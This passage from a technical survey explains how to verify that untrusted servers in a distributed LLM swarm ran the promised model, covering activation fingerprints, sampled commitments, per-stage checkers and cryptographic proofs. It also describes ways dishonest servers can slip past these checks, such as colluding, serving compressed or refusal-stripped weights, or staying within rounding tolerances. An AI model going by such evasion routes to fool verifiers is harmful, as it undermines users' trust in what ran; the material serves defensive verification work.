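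Cooper and colleagues wrote replacement routines that fix the order of every addition. Their results matched bit for bit in all seven cases, and whole models ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as with LayerCast. This makes exact comparison more practical, but it is not yet ready for a volunteer swarm. The guarantee covers the linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, but not attention or normalization. The tests did not include gaming cards or the 8-bit weights that Petals servers used for BLOOM. Every server would also have to run the same routines.

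Grouping similar machines, as BOINC does, would leave fewer servers to choose from. Of the five kinds of GPU in the Petals test, only two appeared in three or more machines. Batch sizes would still differ within a group, so the practical alternative is to accept results that agree within a tolerance.

Outputs differ more when each chain of servers samples its own tokens at random. The Petals client picks the tokens itself, so it can send the same token to every chain and compare activations rather than text. The chains must then advance together, one token at a time. A client can't do this if the service returns finished text.

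The inputs need to match exactly too. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's standard prompt template inserts the current date. When a test ran past midnight, up to 37.6 per cent of prompts seemed to give different answers on different cards, but the changed date caused this rather than the hardware.

### Replicas that fail together

A majority is good evidence only if its members don't share a reason to be wrong. Szajda, Lawson and Owen, in *Toward an Optimal Redundancy Strategy for Distributed Computations*, name collusion as a significant weakness of repeating work on volunteers' computers, apart from the extra computing it requires. If two of the three servers at one stage agree on the same false numbers, they will outvote the honest one, and the client will blame the wrong machine. One person may run both dishonest servers under separate false identities, known as Sybil identities.

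The 85 per cent figure depends on the servers being independent, but a client that picks the three fastest servers for a stage may pick three machines in the same room. Choosing servers at random would reduce that risk but slow the answer.

Servers' results can also match without collusion. If two owners download the same heavily compressed copy of the weights to save memory, their results may agree closely enough to outvote a server that runs the promised version. A server may also copy another's reply to avoid doing the computation. *VeriLLM* guards against copying among its checkers by making each one submit a commitment, a short value that fixes its result, before any of them reveals a result. It also allows an appeal from a small group of checkers to a newly drawn one, in case colluders control the first group. The appeal works only if most checkers in the network are honest.

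### More servers that receive the prompt

Every replica of the first stage receives activations from which it may be able to recover the user's text. If 5 per cent of servers keep copies of what they receive, the chance that at least one first-stage server does so rises from 5 to 14 per cent when each stage runs on three servers instead of one. The chance that at least one server across all stages does so rises from 68 to 97 per cent.

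Yin and colleagues identified this conflict in replicated services generally. Extra replicas protect the answer, but an attacker who wants the data needs to break into only the weakest one. They proposed placing a row of filtering machines between the replicas and the outside world to block replies that differ from the majority. These filters can't protect a prompt in a volunteer swarm, because the person who wants to read the prompt may own the replica and can copy the data without sending anything through the filters.

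## Checking a computation from its activations

A checker that has the finished text can recompute the activations and compare them with a record the server made while generating the answer. This can be faster than having three replicas each generate the same answer.

### Why checking is faster than generating

A checker has all the tokens from the start, unlike the server that generated the answer. It can therefore treat the prompt and answer as one long prompt and compute the activations for every position in a single prefill pass. Attention at each position uses only that token and earlier ones, so these activations should match the original ones up to rounding.

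The pass takes about as much arithmetic as the original run. It saves time because a graphics card generating a single answer spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, whereas a parallel pass fetches them once for all the tokens. In the extreme case of offloading, a check would move the whole BLOOM model onto the card once, while generating 300 tokens would move it 300 times, which would take at least 27 minutes at 5.5 seconds per move.

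In a swarm, checking a finished answer also involves less network delay than generating it. Generating a 300-token answer through a chain of 22 servers takes 6,900 one-way trips, or 23 per token, while checking the finished text in a single pass takes 23 in total.

Estimates of how much faster checking is than generating vary widely. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained with the help of untrusted computers, says checking is up to 100 times faster. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that prefill handles three to five times as many tokens per second as generation. Batching is one likely reason for the gap. A busy server that generates many answers together already shares each fetch of the weights among them, so a parallel pass offers less of a speedup.

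### How TOPLOC works

To compare activations later, the checker needs a record of what the server computed. An ordinary hash, a short value computed from a file, would not work because it changes completely when a single bit changes. Two honest servers with slightly different rounding would produce unrelated hashes. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, designed a fingerprint that stays comparable when the activations differ slightly. It works in five steps:

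1. After every 32 new tokens, the server takes the activations from the model's last layer and finds the 128 largest values and their positions.
2. The server computes a polynomial that passes through these 128 points, with the position as input and the value as output. The coefficients are the fingerprint.
3. The checker runs the whole text through the model in one pass and finds the 128 largest values in its own activations.
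4. The checker evaluates the polynomial at its own 128 positions, which gives the values that the server claims to have had there.
5. The checker compares the two sets of values and accepts the answer if they are close enough.

The polynomial saves space because the checker supplies the positions. For example, a fingerprint might cover only two values, 5 at position 2 and 9 at position 4. The line 2*x* + 1 passes through both points, so the server would send only the coefficients 2 and 1. A checker whose largest values are also at positions 2 and 4 would recover 5 and 9. A checker running a different model would probably find its largest values at other positions, where the line would give numbers that don't match those values.

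The last step compares floating-point numbers by their exponents and mantissas. The exponent sets a number's scale as a power of two, and the mantissa holds its digits. Rounding usually affects only the last digits of the mantissa, while a different model often changes the exponents too. TOPLOC allows some exponents to differ, because two nearly equal numbers, such as 1.99 and 2.01, can fall on either side of a power of two. It rejects the answer if too many exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ by a mean of more than 10 steps or a median of more than 8.

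The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 two-byte values per token. Storing them all for 32 tokens would take 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 262 KB. The fingerprint's 128 coefficients take 256 bytes, and two more bytes store a number that the method uses to fit the positions into 16 bits. That makes 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the size. A 300-token answer needs ten fingerprints, totaling less than 3 KB.

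### TOPLOC's error rates and limits

In Ong and colleagues' tests, TOPLOC detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. It never rejected an honest run, even when the server and the checker used different types of graphics card or performed the arithmetic in a different order. The set of tests was limited, so TOPLOC could still have a small error rate, which would matter to a network that checks millions of answers.

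Error rates in this field are easy to misread because papers use opposite names for the same error. The TOPLOC and SVIP papers call an honest run that fails the check a "false negative", while *VeriLLM* and *DiFR* call it a "false positive". The term "false-flag rate", the share of audited honest jobs that a check flags as dishonest, avoids this confusion.

*TOPLOC* lists three limits. The first is 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, an increasingly common way to save memory. The second is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. The third is unstable prompts, which magnify rounding differences and could make an honest server fail the check.

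Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC, which uses the same thresholds for every model, fails to detect small deviations such as compressed weights. Compression is an obvious shortcut for a volunteer with a small graphics card. The problem seems to be the thresholds rather than the fingerprint, because when they trained a classifier on TOPLOC's measurements for each model, it detected 4-bit weights from only a few tokens.

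The checker also needs the model's weights and a lot of GPU memory, as *TensorCommitments* (2026) points out. Most people who use a swarm do so because they lack that memory. They could occasionally check an answer by offloading, which is slow, or rely on someone with larger machines.

### Checking tokens or activations

A checker can also use the tokens themselves as evidence, a method Karvonen and colleagues call Token-DiFR. Common software picks a token at random by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. The noise depends on a seed, a starting number that fixes the whole random sequence. A checker that knows the seed can repeat the draw, and in the tests it got the server's token more than 98 per cent of the time. When the tokens differ, the checker measures how far the server's token scored below its own choice. If the server is honest, this gap is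 usually small because most differences come from near ties.

The server sends nothing extra, but the checker needs a lot of text because a slightly altered model usually picks the same token as the original, and a matching token doesn't reveal the change. Token-DiFR needed about 300 tokens to detect 4-bit weights and between 1,000 and 5,000 to detect an attention cache stored in 8 bits. Karvonen and colleagues recommend batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens for most purposes, or about 17 to 33 answers of 300 tokens each. The verdict then applies to the whole batch, so one altered answer could go unnoticed.

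Activation-DiFR needs far less text. The server and the checker use a shared random matrix to reduce the thousands of activations for each token to a short list of numbers, between 2 and 32 in the main tests. This compression roughly preserves distances, so the checker can compare the short lists to estimate how far apart the full ones are. Activations differ even when the chosen token is the same, so every token is informative. The method detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and some deviations from one. For a noisier model with 30 billion parameters, it needed 16 to 20 tokens to detect the 8-bit cache.

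Activation-DiFR's fingerprints are also smaller than TOPLOC's. For near-perfect detection of the 8-bit cache in Llama 3.1 8B, Activation-DiFR needed an average of 0.375 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 0.75. In the hardest test, which used the 30-billion-parameter model with different cards for the server and the checker, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token to reach a slightly lower standard and TOPLOC needed 32.

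Neither kind of activation fingerprint shows how the server chose the text. A provider could produce an answer some other way, run it through the named model once and submit a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend combining the activation check with the token check when an application needs the highest confidence. This weakness matters less in Petals, where the client picks every token, than in systems where a gateway or the last server picks them.

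### A test that doesn't require the model

*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for users who cannot run the model themselves. It requires a platform that connects users with providers. The platform trains a small network to infer facts about a prompt, such as which words it contains, from the named model's last-layer activations. Because the network is trained only on that model's activations, it should do badly on those from any other model.

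The provider runs the first part of this network and returns the result, a list of about 4 KB, with its answer. The user runs the rest and checks whether the output fits the prompt, which takes less than a hundredth of a second. A provider that knew the expected output could make up a list that produces it, and in a version without protection such lists passed 99.9 per cent of the time. SVIP therefore makes the expected output depend on a secret that the platform gives to the user but not to the provider.

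In tests with five models of 13 to 70 billion parameters, SVIP wrongly flagged the genuine model on an average of 3.49 per cent of prompts and accepted smaller substitutes less than 3 per cent of the time. Text alone is much weaker evidence. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize Llama 2 13B from its answers, it rejected 36.1 per cent of the genuine answers and accepted 58.9 per cent of those from smaller models.

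Sun and colleagues calculate that 30 prompts are enough to bring both kinds of error below 1 in 100,000, assuming the provider uses the same model every time. At SVIP's error rates, an honest provider would pass 96.5 per cent of the tests and one that used a smaller model for a tenth of its prompts would pass about 87 per cent, a difference too small to detect reliably with 30 prompts.

### Committing before the check

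Checking every answer would take too much computation, so most schemes check a sample. This works only if the server's operator can't tell which answers are in the sample. An operator who knew in advance could do those jobs properly and cheat on the rest. If the operator found out afterwards, they could run the correct model then and present the results as the original work.

The server therefore has to send a commitment before it learns whether anyone will check. A TOPLOC fingerprint can serve as one if the server sends it with every answer. The computers that generate text for *INTELLECT-2* do this, and they don't know which batches the project's validators will check. The project pays for valid batches and penalizes invalid ones, so cheating on any batch risks a penalty.

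*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) argues that SVIP lacks this protection. Liu treats SVIP's test as a request that comes after the answer, so a provider could serve users with a cheap model and run the named model only for the test. Every substitute Liu tried this way passed an SVIP-style test. Sun and colleagues describe the list as arriving with the answer, but the provider computes it from the prompt alone, so it still doesn't show which model wrote the answer.

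Liu's alternative makes the provider commit to a summary of its activations at every position. It uses a Merkle tree, which condenses many entries into one short value and lets the provider later prove that any entries it reveals were among the originals. The checker picks which positions to check only after receiving the commitment. All 17 substitutes failed this test. The commitment added 18.5 per cent to the running time for a single request, but at most 2.1 per cent for batches of 32.

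A commitment fixes what the provider claims to have computed, but does not prove that the answer came from that computation. A provider could still run both models, commit to the activations of the right one and return the other's answer. In Liu's set-up this took 97 per cent as long as honest service, so it would save almost no computing time, though a provider who wants to alter the answers might do it anyway.

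In a chain, a server could also commit to correct activations but send different ones to the next server. The recipient has to compare the activations it receives with the commitment.

### Finding the stage that went wrong

When a model's layers are split across a chain of servers, a fingerprint of the last layer can show that something differed but not which server caused it, because an error at any earlier stage also changes the last server's activations.

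| Method | What the server supplies | What the checker runs | Does it name the server in a chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | The whole model, once | No |
| Token-DiFR | The tokens and the seed | The whole model, once | No |
| Activation-DiFR | A few numbers per token | The whole model, once | Not from the last layer alone |
| SVIP | About 4 KB per prompt | Part of a small network | No |
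| VeriLLM | A signed commitment at every stage | One stage, once | Yes, within its numerical tolerance |

*VeriLLM*, from the company behind Parallax, describes a way to check each stage separately. A central scheduler passes the activations from stage to stage and keeps a copy. Each server signs a commitment to its output for every token. To check the sixth stage later, for example, a checker runs the recorded output of the fifth through the sixth stage's layers and compares the result with what the sixth server sent.

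This comparison separates a server's own errors from those it inherited. If the fifth server alters its output, the sixth server still passes, because the checker starts from the same altered input that server received. The fifth server fails its own check, and its signature prevents it from denying what it sent.

Each checker needs memory for only one stage, so an 8 GB card could check a stage of BLOOM with 8-bit weights. Checkers can work on all the stages at the same time because the recorded activations provide their inputs. But the records are large. For a model of GPT-3's size split into 22 stages, a 640-token text would produce about 330 MiB of activations. The checkers of the first stage also receive the prompt and the answer as plain tokens, so the user has to trust them with the text.

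According to *VeriLLM*, checking takes about 1 per cent as much computing as inference, but the paper's own timings are somewhat higher. With a seven-billion-parameter model, a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer, generation took 1,278 milliseconds and the checkers' pass took 33, or 2.6 per cent as long. Recording the results on a blockchain took another 15 milliseconds. The checkers work in parallel, so assigning several to each stage uses more computing than these times suggest.

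### Paying and checking the checkers

Most jobs are run honestly, so a checker could save effort by approving everything. VeriLLM discourages this by requiring each checker to commit to the activations it computed. A random draw then selects some positions, and the checker has to reveal its values there. A checker that skipped the work is very unlikely to have values that match.

The payments also depend on agreement. In *VeriLLM*'s example, checkers who agree with the majority earn 6 units and those who disagree lose 2. A server that fails the test also loses 2, but it can pay 8 to have a new group of checkers repeat the test. If it wins the appeal, it gets the 8 back and earns the normal 6. If it loses, it loses 10 in total. An honest server has a reason to appeal because it can expect to win, while a dishonest one usually does better to accept the first penalty.

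Rewarding agreement is risky when checkers collude, because they can outvote an honest checker, who is then penalized unless a further round overturns the decision. The paper is also inconsistent about how many checkers must be honest. Its main analysis relies on an honest majority across the network, while its discussion of limitations requires only one honest checker per task.

One honest checker is enough only if it can convince everyone else that the majority is wrong. VeriLLM lets that checker submit a cryptographic proof of the error. But VeriLLM also calls such proofs impractical for large language models because they take far more computing than inference. Until they become practical, a user should rely on the stricter condition that most checkers are honest.

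### Trusted verifiers between stages

Training experiments also suggest that checks between stages help locate faults. *SENTINEL* routes all communication between a model's stages through trusted verifiers during training. Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations and of the gradients, the signals that travel back through the stages to adjust the weights. It flags any worker whose output is too far from the average. This involves no recomputation and takes so little computing that a verifier can run without a graphics card.

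When a verifier flags a worker, it alerts the verifiers at later stages, which then attribute any anomalies in the same batch to the earlier fault. Otherwise, they could flag honest workers for errors those workers had only passed on.

The main experiments used 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious, to train a Llama model with 0.6 billion parameters. When malicious workers sent zeros instead of activations, the verifiers banned all of them after an average of 6.5 training steps and banned no honest workers. Noise as strong as the original signal was harder to detect. The verifiers caught 91.7 per cent of the workers that added it, and 15.4 per cent of the workers they banned were honest.

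Results were worse in tests with a 1.2-billion-parameter model and a larger share of malicious workers. The verifiers caught none of the workers that added noise. They caught every worker that sent outdated activations, but 62.5 per cent of the workers they flagged in that test were honest. The researchers had not tuned the settings for this model.

The undetected noise did little damage to the finished model. That is less reassuring for inference, because a training run can dilute an error across thousands of batches, while a user may ask only one question. SENTINEL also bans a worker for moderate deviations only after five violations, and by then a swarm could have returned several bad answers.

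Its other assumptions would be hard to meet in a public swarm. Most workers at each stage must be honest, trusted workers must run the first and last layers, and every worker must be honest for an initial period of training. Someone also has to run the verifiers, which must be honest too.

### How much difference to tolerate

All the activation comparisons above must allow for rounding, and the size of the allowance affects both kinds of error. *VeriLLM* compared 1,024 values from a seven-billion-parameter model on a gaming card and a Mac. The exponents differed in 30 of them when both machines ran the full model, and in 170 when the gaming card ran a compressed version. A limit of 5 per cent, or about 51 values, clearly separates the full model from the compressed one.

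The honest run passed VeriLLM's other thresholds by smaller margins. One requires that more than 80 per cent of the values with matching exponents have similar mantissas, and the honest run reached 81 per cent. With all the thresholds in place, the check detected 99.85 per cent of dishonest runs at a false-flag rate of 1.9 per cent. Reducing the limit on differing exponents from 5 to 2 per cent cut the share of dishonest runs the check missed from 0.15 to 0.03 per cent, but raised the false-flag rate to 5.2 per cent.

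The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of servers in a chain. If each of 22 honest servers had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of failing its check, at least one would fail in 34 per cent of answers for which every server was checked. A swarm that banned servers after one failure would soon lose many honest volunteers.

Someone also has to decide how much variation to allow between honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues ran the same 30-billion-parameter model in two widely used software packages. Switching packages changed the results about as much as storing the attention cache in 8 bits did within one package. They judged this too much to accept and left the second package out of their main set of honest runs. A volunteer using that package could therefore fail the check without having cheated, so volunteers would need to know which software and numerical formats the swarm accepts.

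Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Blind Spots of Detection* that activation checks can't reliably trace deliberate deviations to their source, because the checks allow for the numerical variation that occurs in honest computation.

Comparing results exactly would remove the need for a tolerance. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces the rounding of Nvidia's matrix processors on an ordinary processor, so an auditor can repeat a calculation without the same card. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) predicts the exact outputs of language models on Nvidia's L40, L40S, A100 and H100 cards. The servers can keep their usual software because the checker simulates the card's rounding.

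These four are data-centre cards, but many volunteers have gaming cards or Macs. The checker also has to know each server's hardware, software and batch size, because all three affect rounding. The hardware and software rarely change while a server is running, but the batch size varies with the number of requests, so the server would have to record it for every step.

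## Asking for a proof, or settling a dispute

Checking activations against a record requires someone to rerun at least one stage of the model. A cryptographic proof avoids this. The server sends its answer with a file showing that it did the computation correctly, and the client can check the file without holding the model's weights. Computer scientists call this verifiable computation. Making the proof takes much more computing than producing the answer. It takes less computing to accept each result unless someone disputes it, and then recheck only the disputed step.

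### What a proof guarantees

The most important property of a proof system is soundness, which means a false claim has only a negligible chance of passing the check. Many systems also offer zero knowledge, which means the checker learns nothing from the proof except that the claim is true. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) wanted this property in *zkLLM* for companies that keep their weights secret, because an ordinary proof can leak information about the weights.

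A swarm that runs open weights doesn't need to hide them. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't hide the prompt from the servers, which still have to process it. Hiding the prompt requires other methods, such as protocols that divide each computation between two servers.

### Checking a product without repeating it

Multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, accounts for most of a transformer's arithmetic. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check such a product without recomputing it. Suppose a client asks a server to multiply matrix *A*, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by matrix *B*, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the server returns a matrix *C* with 51 in place of 50. The client picks a random list of zeros and ones, such as (1, 1), and does three small multiplications:

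- *B* × (1, 1) = (11, 15)
- *A* × (11, 15) = (41, 93)
- *C* × (1, 1) = (41, 94)

The last two results would be equal if *C* were correct, so the client rejects it.

With (1, 0), the client would have got (19, 43) both times and missed the error, because the zero cancels the second column. A random list of zeros and ones reveals any wrong product at least half the time, so using 20 independent lists reduces the chance of missing it to less than one in a million. Drawing the entries from a larger range is more efficient, because with 1,000 possible values for each entry, the client has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing an error with a single list.

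Freivalds' check saves more work as the matrices get larger. For two square matrices with 12,288 rows, the width of a GPT-3-sized model, the usual method takes about 1.9 trillion multiplications. Freivalds' check takes about 450 million, or 4,096 times fewer.

The server must return *C* before it learns which list the client will use. If it knew the client would pick (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column. The client also needs all three matrices, including the weights, which is too much data for most users of a swarm.

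### From one product to a whole model

The sum-check protocol applies a similar random test to long sums, and the client needs much less data. Every entry in a matrix product is a sum, so the server can restate the claim that a product is correct as a claim about one large sum. The terms of this sum are the values of a polynomial with each variable set to 0 or 1.

Take the polynomial 2*x* + 3*y* + *xy*. Its values for the four combinations of 0 and 1 are 0, 2, 3 and 6, so the server claims a total of 11. The check then proceeds as follows:

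1. The server adds up the cases *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 and sends the result, 5*x* + 3. The client confirms that its values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11.
2. The client picks a random number for *x*, such as 4, where 5*x* + 3 equals 23.
3. The server sets *x* to 4 in the original polynomial and sends the result, 7*y* + 8. The client confirms that its values at *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, which are 8 and 15, add up to 23.
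4. The client picks a random number for *y*, such as 5, where 7*y* + 8 equals 43. It then works out the original polynomial at *x* = 4 and *y* = 5, gets 43 as well, and accepts the total.

If the server had claimed a total of 12, it would have had to send a different formula in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a random *x* would almost certainly leave the server with another false claim, and the client would detect the error at the end through its own calculation. Each round removes one variable and halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds.

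In a real model, the last step depends on the weights. The server commits to the weights in advance so that it can prove the one value the client needs without sending them. The server can also replace the client's random choices with numbers computed from a hash of the messages so far, which turns the whole exchange into a single file that anyone can check later.

Some steps in a transformer are not sums or products. One is softmax, which turns attention scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Proof systems handle these steps with lookup arguments. The server and the client agree on a table that lists the output for every possible input, and the server proves that each input-output pair it used appears in the table.

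A table for 24-bit inputs would need 16.8 million rows. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes splitting long inputs into pieces of about 5 to 12 bits, and a table for a 12-bit piece has only 4,096 rows. Softmax is harder because each output depends on a whole row of scores. In *zkLLM*, the server looks up the exponential of each piece and multiplies the results, since the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. It also proves that every row adds up to 1.

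### Why the model has to use integers

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. Because of rounding differences, ordinary floating-point inference has no single correct output to prove, as Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable*. Developers therefore convert the weights and activations to whole numbers, which have the same sum in any order.

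Working with remainders can let a false equation pass. If the prime were 7, 3 × 5 = 1 would pass, because 15 leaves a remainder of 1. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and a single sum in a large model can reach more than 500 million. The system therefore includes limits that keep both sides of every equation below the prime.

The conversion can make the model less accurate. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weights model with 32 billion parameters, had the same most likely token as the 16-bit version at 86.3 per cent of positions. On two newer Qwen3 models, the integer versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the 16-bit ones on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The proof covers only the integer version, so a user who relies on safety tests of the original model would want someone to repeat them on that version.

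### What proofs cost in 2026

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents the first system that efficiently proves every token of an answer. The system proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3, and checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. At 86 tokens a minute, proving a 300-token answer would take about three and a half minutes. Spreading the work over several machines raises the rate to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute and reduces the memory each machine needs.

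These models are small. GPT-2 comes in versions with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) independently tested DeepProve on a model with 270 million parameters, which is the size of the smallest Gemma 3 and about 1/650 the size of BLOOM.

On an ordinary processor, that test reached 57.1 tokens a minute for a 512-token text, or 89 per cent of the developers' reported rate. The 57.1 figure excludes the time DeepProve spends running the model and recording its intermediate values. With that time included, the job took 1,615 seconds, or about 19 tokens a minute. With a graphics card, a 1,024-token text took 1,278 seconds and required 260 GB of ordinary memory, far more than most volunteers have.

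Short answers take disproportionately long to prove. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) used DeepProve's software to prove 16 tokens of the smallest GPT-2, which took 104 seconds on 32 processor threads. The 774-million-parameter version took 526 seconds. Increasing the text from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied the time by only about 1.8, so much of the time doesn't depend on length.

The table compares DeepProve with zkLLM, an earlier system, and Sable, a newer one. The rates for zkLLM and Sable are the length of the text divided by the proving time, and DeepProve's proof sizes come from the independent test. The systems were not all tested on the same hardware.

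| System | Model | Tokens proved per minute | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 13B | 153 | 3.95 seconds | 188 KB |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 | 86 | 1 to 3.7 seconds | 13 to 18 MB |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 2,657 | 19 seconds | 141 MB |

With zkLLM, the server took 986 seconds to commit to the weights, which it needs to do only once, and then 803 seconds to make the proof for a text of 2,048 tokens. This rate looks better than DeepProve's even though the model is far larger, but the two papers disagree about what zkLLM covers. *zkLLM* describes a proof of the entire inference process, while Gailly and colleagues say that zkLLM handles only certain components, such as softmax.

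Sable, published in November, proves 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one workstation card. That is 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model on the same text, and it costs about 6.4 cents at public rental prices. The proof also covers the random choice of tokens and where the answer stops. It is not zero-knowledge, so Solberg recommends it for models with open weights. As recently as 2025, *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues) put the overhead of a proof at 10,000 times the original computation or more.

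Anthropic's FlashProve works with a still larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses about 16 billion for each token. According to Solberg, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second on one H100 card and keeps the weights hidden. That rate counts all the tokens in a 1,024-token window, although by default each proof checks only the token that follows the window. The startup Attestable reported 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B in August. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that Attestable hasn't named its proof system, so outsiders can't examine its soundness.

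*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) is meant to make proofs easier to build for new models. It divides a model into reusable operations, each with its own proof method, and combines them for different architectures. The client and server don't have to exchange messages while the server makes the proof. Yang and colleagues report smaller proofs, checking that takes less computation, and better numerical accuracy. They also say the system outperforms earlier ones that prove a whole model.

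Some systems reduce the work by proving only part of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of the layers and includes a single run on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. That model has 80 layers, so if a server altered one and the checker sampled eight at random, the checker would miss the change 90 per cent of the time.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the server commits to all its activations and later reveals those along one path through the network. For Llama 2 7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a zkLLM proof took 388.3 seconds. The method is faster because it replaces cryptographic assumptions with assumptions about how well activations separate one model from another, which gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof.

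### Committing to the right weights

A valid proof shows that the answer came from the weights the server committed to, but those may not be the weights the user wanted. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) stresses that the proof doesn't tie the answer to any outside reference model. If the server had committed to a copy of the model with its refusals removed, its proofs would be equally valid.

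When a model's weights are open, anyone can check the server's commitment in Sable by converting the published weights to integers with a fixed program, computing the commitment and comparing the two. One person has to do this once per model, and users who trust that person can reuse the value. A user who accepts the value from whoever runs the servers has no assurance that it matches the published weights.

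### Narrowing a dispute to one step

In 2013, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed refereed delegation, which provides a guarantee with less computation. The client gives the same program to two or more servers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee works out which server is wrong. The client can be the referee even if its computer is too weak to run the whole program.

Two servers that run the same program on the same input and reach different results must have diverged at some step. Suppose the program has 1,024 steps. A referee asks both servers for a hash of everything in memory after step 512. If the hashes match, the servers diverged later; otherwise they diverged by that step. Each question halves the range, so ten questions isolate a single step. The referee runs that step and rejects the server that got it wrong.

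With a referee, the client gets the correct result if at least one server is honest, whereas a vote requires an honest majority. In the example of BLOOM split into 22 stages with 5 per cent of servers dishonest, if two servers ran each stage, every stage would have at least one honest server 95 per cent of the time. A vote among three servers per stage would be safe 85 per cent of the time. The referee can't help if all the servers for a stage return the same false result, because no dispute arises.

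### Verde makes honest results identical

The original method suits ordinary programs that run one instruction at a time, but a language model takes up many gigabytes of memory, and a graphics card performs thousands of operations at once. Arun and colleagues, most of whom work at Gensyn, adapted the method by treating a model as a sequence of operators, such as matrix multiplications. In a dispute, each server sends a list of hashes covering every operator's inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first place where the two lists differ.

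The referee can often settle the dispute without running anything. If one server used the wrong operator, for example, the model's description shows which server is right. The referee has to calculate only when both servers report the same operator and inputs but different outputs. According to Arun and colleagues, this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

For this to work, honest servers must produce identical bits. Verde uses a library called RepOps, which performs additions in a fixed order on every card. This made a one-billion-parameter Llama model 58 per cent slower on a 40 GB data-centre card and 218 per cent slower on an older 16 GB card. An eight-billion-parameter model ran 98 per cent slower on an 80 GB card.

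RepOps also stores numbers in 32 bits, twice the usual size, so a single layer of BLOOM would take up nearly 10 GB. That is too much for the 8 GB gaming cards in the earlier examples.

### TAO allows for rounding

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) accepts small rounding differences between runs instead of eliminating them. One server runs the job, puts down a deposit, and posts a commitment to the model, the input and the output. The result becomes final unless someone challenges it within a set time. A challenger reruns the job and starts a dispute if the results differ by more than rounding would explain.

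The server then divides the model into parts, and the challenger picks the first part with too large a difference. They repeat this until one operator remains. The tested models had 1,000 to 5,000 operators, and splitting them in two each time took 11 to 13 rounds. For BERT-large, an older language model, splitting into 12 or more parts reduced this to about three rounds.

TAO checks the last operator against one of two limits. The theoretical limit comes from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. When a card adds *n* numbers, the error is at most about (*n* − 1)*u* times the sum of their absolute values, where *u* is the largest relative error from a single rounding. For 32-bit numbers, *u* is about 0.00000006, so with 4,096 numbers the limit is 0.024 per cent of that sum. Because rounding errors partly cancel out, TAO uses a tighter limit of about 4*u*√(*n* − 1) times the same sum, or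 0.0015 per cent in this example, which holds with a probability of at least 99.93 per cent.

Yao and colleagues set the empirical limit by running each model on four types of card, recording the largest differences at every operator and multiplying them by three as a safety margin. For language models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

They then tested whether a dishonest server could change the model's output while keeping every alteration within the limits. No attempt succeeded under the empirical limits, but up to 2.4 per cent succeeded under the theoretical ones on Qwen3-8B, depending on how unlikely the target token was. If an output passes the theoretical check but the challenger still objects, a committee reruns that one operator and votes using the empirical limits.

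The system raised no disputes in 1,000 honest runs, but a sample of that size can't rule out a false-flag rate as high as about 0.3 per cent, or one job in 330.

### Overhead, delay and trust

| Method | Computing when everyone is honest | Delay | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | The original run, plus a proof that takes 41 to 50 times as long | 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens and 19 to check them | The cryptography and the commitment to the weights |
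| Verde | About four ordinary runs for an eight-billion-parameter Llama | Until the slower of two servers finishes | At least one of the servers, and the referee |
| TAO | 0.3 per cent more time for Qwen3-8B, plus any reruns by challengers | Until the time for challenges ends | That someone will check, that the coordinator keeps honest records, and that most of the committee is honest |

A TAO dispute requires the challenger to do 0.39 to 1.24 times the computing of one pass through the model, in addition to the rerun that revealed the problem. The user can read the answer immediately but has to wait to find out whether a dispute will overturn it.

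TAO has low overhead, but a result can become final simply because nobody checked it. TAO therefore combines voluntary challenges with random audits and penalties. Challengers need the prompt to repeat the job, so letting anyone challenge an answer means showing the prompt to strangers. Challengers also need hardware comparable to the original server's.

### Disputes in a split chain

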